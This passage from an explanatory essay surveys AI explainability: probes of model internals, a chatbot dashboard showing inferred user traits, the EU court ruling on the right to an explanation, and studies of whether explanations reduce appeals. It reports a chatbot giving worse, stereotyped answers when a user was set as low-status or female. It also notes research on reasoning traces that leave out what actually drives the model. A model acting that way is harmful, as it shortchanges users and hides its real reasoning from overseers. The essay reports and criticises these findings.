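A trace cannot reveal something the model never puts into words, such as an impression that the user is poor, but researchers can look for it in the network. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that probes, small programs that read a network's internal state, could predict whether a model would use a planted hint before its trace began. These probes did as well as a language model that read the entire trace, and probes that read the state after the trace did even better. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put the internal computation into words at each step of a trace to find where the trace stops being faithful.

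Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes to build a display for chatbot users. It sat beside the chat window and showed the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage.

The model was Llama 2 Chat, which at each layer represents a piece of text as 5,120 numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability:

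p = σ(θ · x)

where x is the list of internal numbers, θ is the list of weights, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. To find the weights, the researchers needed conversations with users whose characteristics they knew, so they had language models play the users in 13,900 invented conversations. For each reading, the program added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and measured the network's state at that point. On invented conversations that it had not seen in training, the best probe for each characteristic was right 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

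A probe may detect information that a network contains but does not use. Chen and colleagues therefore pushed the chatbot's internal state in the direction a probe had found and checked whether its answers changed. They compared answers under opposite settings of a user characteristic, such as high and low socioeconomic status, and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its setting. GPT-4 did so correctly for 80 to 93 per cent of the questions, depending on the characteristic. A second set of probes, trained on the state at the end of the user's message, raised this to between 93 and 100 per cent. In one case, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed there were no direct flights when the user's status was set to low.

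The researchers used the second set for buttons that let users change the model's guesses. The dashboard therefore displays something closely related to what the buttons alter, but not quite the same. It shows what the model tends to guess when an added sentence prompts it to, which may differ from what the model uses to plan somebody's holiday.

Nineteen people used the system to ask for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They tried an ordinary chat window, one with the display, and one with both the display and the buttons. After six turns of conversation, the chatbot's guesses about age, gender and education matched people's own descriptions 78 per cent of the time. Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had such a profile of them or that it was so accurate.

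Many participants used the buttons to see how the chatbot would treat somebody else, and nearly half identified biased answers. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got one for eight days when he set his status to low. Three people received more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. A fourth participant, a woman, also got better answers that way, and said it made her sad that the settings that produced them "didn't actually match my profile".

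The display was sometimes most useful when it was wrong about the user. The chatbot was suggesting dresses to one man, and the display showed him as female. The label was wrong, but it accurately reflected the model's estimate of his gender, which explained the suggestions. He could then correct the estimate with a button.

People rated their wish to see the model's guesses at 6.11 out of 7, but several found it uncomfortable to watch a machine assess them, particularly when it was wrong. Seven worried about privacy, and some of them feared that companies would use the guesses for advertising. One pointed out that a poor person might dislike having to set their own status to low. Averaged over whole conversations, the guesses were right 70.4 per cent of the time for men and 58.6 per cent for women, so women had more to correct. Ten people linked their trust to how accurate the guesses were,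 while others often lost trust when they discovered stereotypes.

The study did not test whether the dashboard helped people predict the chatbot's answers. All the participants had degrees, nine had doctorates, and most had a background in science or technology, so they were not typical lay users. People with less education might be more uncomfortable with a panel that estimates their education level, or might find it more useful.

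The choice of characteristics also limits what such a display can show. The researchers picked four, and dropped a non-binary category for gender because it was confused with sexual orientation in the invented conversations. Participants asked for finer categories and for other characteristics, such as ethnicity. The loan applicant might want to know whether the chatbot had classed her as a bad risk when it advised her to wait, but the dashboard could show this only if someone had already trained a probe to detect it.

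## What explanation are people entitled to, and does it make them accept a decision?

Companies mostly choose how to explain their systems. In the European Union, however, if a program refuses someone's application, that person may have a legal right to an explanation, and the EU's highest court has ruled on what the explanation must contain.

### A refused phone contract

The main judgment on this right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A customer, CK, wanted a €10-a-month mobile phone contract in Austria. The operator turned her down because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer-law blog, her credit score was good.

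CK asked for meaningful information about the "logic involved", which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) grants to people who face certain automated decisions. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), she wanted to understand the basis of the calculation and correct it if necessary. An Austrian court found that the agency had neither given her this information nor adequately explained why it couldn't. That ruling was final, but the court that had to enforce it was unsure what the agency had to disclose, so in 2022 it asked the Court of Justice.

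On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that CK can require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. The law firm Bristows quotes two examples of inadequate explanations from the judgment: "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" and a detailed description of every step in the process. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell her the extent to which different data would have changed the result, which is roughly a counterfactual explanation.

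The word "actually" makes faithfulness part of the legal standard, so an explanation that is merely plausible would fail it.

The agency had also claimed trade secrecy. Under the judgment, a company that does so must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied customers access to trade secrets was therefore unlawful. An authority that has seen the formula could also compare it with the explanation.

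### Two newer rights

Two newer EU laws also give people a right to an explanation. One is the revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) discusses alongside the GDPR's. The other is the AI Act, whose Article 86 covers "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, including programs for recruitment and for judging creditworthiness (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk).

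| | GDPR, Article 15 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A program alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data | Someone uses a high-risk system's output for a decision with such effects, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
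| What the person can ask for | Meaningful information about the logic involved | A clear explanation, human intervention and a review | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Start date | In force since 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026, but see below |

The GDPR's condition is broader than it looks. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if it plays a determining role in the lender's decision.

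The status of Article 86 is less clear. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives its start date as 2 August 2026, and an amending law that took effect in July 2026 left the article unchanged. But as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains, the amendment postponed the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The amendment doesn't settle whether Article 86 covers those systems before then. A lender could argue that its program does not yet have the legal status the article requires, and an applicant could reply that the Annex III list already exists.

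It also contains a large exception for older systems. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems in use before the postponed date only if they later significantly change the design. Public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Read literally, this could let a private lender use a program from 2026 for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86.

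Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. A loan applicant in an EU country would therefore probably rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive. Article 86 could matter more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects partly on a program's advice, because the GDPR right may not cover a decision in which a person had real influence.

### What would satisfy the Court?

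No standard type of explanation clearly meets the Court's requirements by itself. A counterfactual may leave out most of the data. A refused applicant told that "a loan of £2,000 would have passed" would not learn that the lender considered her employment. A Shapley chart lists the inputs, but its figures depend on a comparison group she may know nothing about. LIME has a more basic problem because it describes a stand-in for the model, whereas the Court asked for the procedure actually applied. She would also learn little about the procedure from the records of three similar customers, which are other people's personal data.

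The ruling on formulas should not rule out every transparent model. The Court objected to complex formulas because people cannot understand them, and a points table helped people in the French loan experiment. The invented lender could write:

*We recorded two years in your present job and a request for £4,000. Everyone starts with 10 points. We add 3 for each year in the job and take off 2 for each £1,000 requested. You scored 8 and needed 12. A loan of £2,000 would have passed.*

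This gives the whole rule, the data and a counterfactual in a few lines. A lender with hundreds of interacting inputs would have to leave most of them out, and the press release does not specify how many factors would be enough.

In its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for much more. It wants explanations under Article 86 to state the system's purpose, the specific data used and how the company reached the result. They should also help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight. BEUC wants companies to offer explanations without waiting for a request. If a company thinks it owes no explanation, it should give its reasons within a short deadline, and the customer could then complain to the authorities. BEUC warns that without clear guidelines, the right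 could become "a purely formal obligation".

BEUC's aim fits the judgment, but it is hard to achieve by explaining the model. Whether anyone supervised the program is a fact about the company, which a chart of inputs doesn't show. A company that had failed to supervise its program would also have to admit the breach to the person most likely to complain.

### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

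*The Hollow Explanation* summarises three critical papers from 2026. A systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber finds that most research meant to connect the law with explainable AI fails to do so. The legal scholar Łukasz Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular explanation methods are mathematically unable to show someone whether the decision about them was wrong.

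Shapley values show why such an argument is plausible. They depend only on the model and the data, so the applicant's values would be the same whether or not she would have repaid the loan. A counterfactual search also uses only the model and her data. Whether refusing her was a mistake depends on whether she would have repaid, which nobody will ever observe because the lender refused her.

But some explanations can reveal other kinds of error in a decision. Suppose the applicant has been in her job for four years and the lender's record is out of date. Her correct score would be 12 − 8 + 10 = 14, enough for the full £4,000. She could spot the mistake from the letter above, because it states the recorded figure. If she had only the counterfactual, she couldn't spot it, and might respond by borrowing half of what the lender's own rule entitled her to. CK, who reportedly had a good score and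 was refused anyway, had a similar reason to ask what had happened.

Discrimination is harder to find this way, because one refusal does not show how the program treats other people, and a dishonest company can manipulate the explanation. The critics are therefore right that these methods can't certify a decision as correct, but a person can sometimes challenge a refusal just by showing that one entry is wrong.

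### When do people prefer accuracy?

A legal right to an explanation might be unwelcome if it forced companies to use less accurate systems. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger et al., 2022) reports seven studies of this trade-off with 2,475 people. Participants valued interpretable AI across many uses, especially when the stakes were high or the system was distributing something scarce. But in those same conditions, they put accuracy first when they had to give up some of it for interpretability.

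*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports more varied views from two citizens' juries in Britain. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days to compare three systems that differed in accuracy and in how well their decisions could be explained. The jurors favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys with patients. For hiring and criminal justice, they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more.

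The jurors' reasons help explain this difference. They thought explanations would let people learn and improve their prospects, and help humans find and correct bias. A rejected job applicant can use a reason to prepare for the next application, while a stroke patient mostly needs a quick, correct diagnosis. High stakes alone can't explain the difference, since a criminal case is serious too.

The votes of only 36 jurors are not a reliable estimate of national opinion, but the jurors had days to hear evidence and discuss it, which survey participants rarely get. Both projects asked people how much they value explanations in principle, but did not test whether they could use one. Someone who expects an explanation to expose bias may value it less after receiving a chart that cannot do so.

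For loans, the choice may often be unnecessary, because a plain weighted sum did almost as well as a neural network on the credit records that Dubey and colleagues used.

### Accepting an unfavourable ruling

Courts and companies may also explain decisions so that people accept them more readily. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin tested whether explanations have this effect with 859 adults in the UK, according to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. Participants imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

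On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal changed as follows:

| Explanation | Intention to appeal (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI works | 4.46 |
| How it reached this recommendation | 4.33 |

Even with an explanation, the average intention to appeal stayed above the midpoint of the scale. The participants were imagining a ruling, whereas someone who has really lost a case has money or freedom at stake and may have a lawyer to consult.

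The researchers attribute much of the effect to fairness. People who received an explanation felt that the court respected them, and this feeling accounted statistically for between 61 and 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations show that the court respects people's need to understand. Respect has value even for someone who loses, and a court that refuses to explain itself gives people a good reason to distrust it. But an explanation can show respect without giving any evidence that the ruling was correct.

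The general explanation of how the AI works applies equally to good and bad rulings, so by itself it gives a losing party little reason to think that this ruling was right. It still lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the explanation of the particular recommendation, which lowered it by 0.93 points. Most of the 0.93-point reduction may therefore have had little to do with what people learned about their own case.

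### Are fewer appeals a good result?

Appeals take time and money, and one with no prospect of success helps nobody, so a court would reasonably welcome an explanation that persuaded people to drop such cases. But a fall in the total number of appeals doesn't show whether the appeals people dropped were the hopeless ones.

In a hypothetical set of 100 unfavourable rulings, 20 are wrong, and an appeal always corrects a wrong ruling. Without explanations, 60 per cent of people appeal, whether their ruling is right or wrong. An explanation that only reassures people lowers the rate to 45 per cent for both groups. An informative explanation helps people tell whether their ruling is wrong, so 80 per cent of those with a wrong ruling appeal, but only 30 per cent of the others do.

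| Explanation | Total appeals | Wrong rulings corrected | Wrong rulings left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 12 | 8 |
| Reassuring | 45 | 9 | 11 |
| Informative | 40 | 16 | 4 |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals, but the reassuring one leaves three more people with a wrong ruling than no explanation would. This is the same problem as with appropriate reliance. The press release gives no separate figures for right and wrong rulings, so the Dublin experiment's results fit either kind of explanation.

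An appeal can also help people other than the one who brings it. If a program misreads a certain kind of record, the first successful challenge may lead the court or company to fix the program for everyone. BEUC also argues that companies are less likely to use unfair criteria if they expect customers to find out.

The Court of Justice linked the right to an explanation to the customer's ability to challenge the decision. By that standard, an explanation succeeds if it leads more people to object to wrong decisions, even if it also makes customers trust the company less. Researchers could test this by planting an error in some of the decisions, such as another person's criminal conviction, and counting how many people notice it and appeal.
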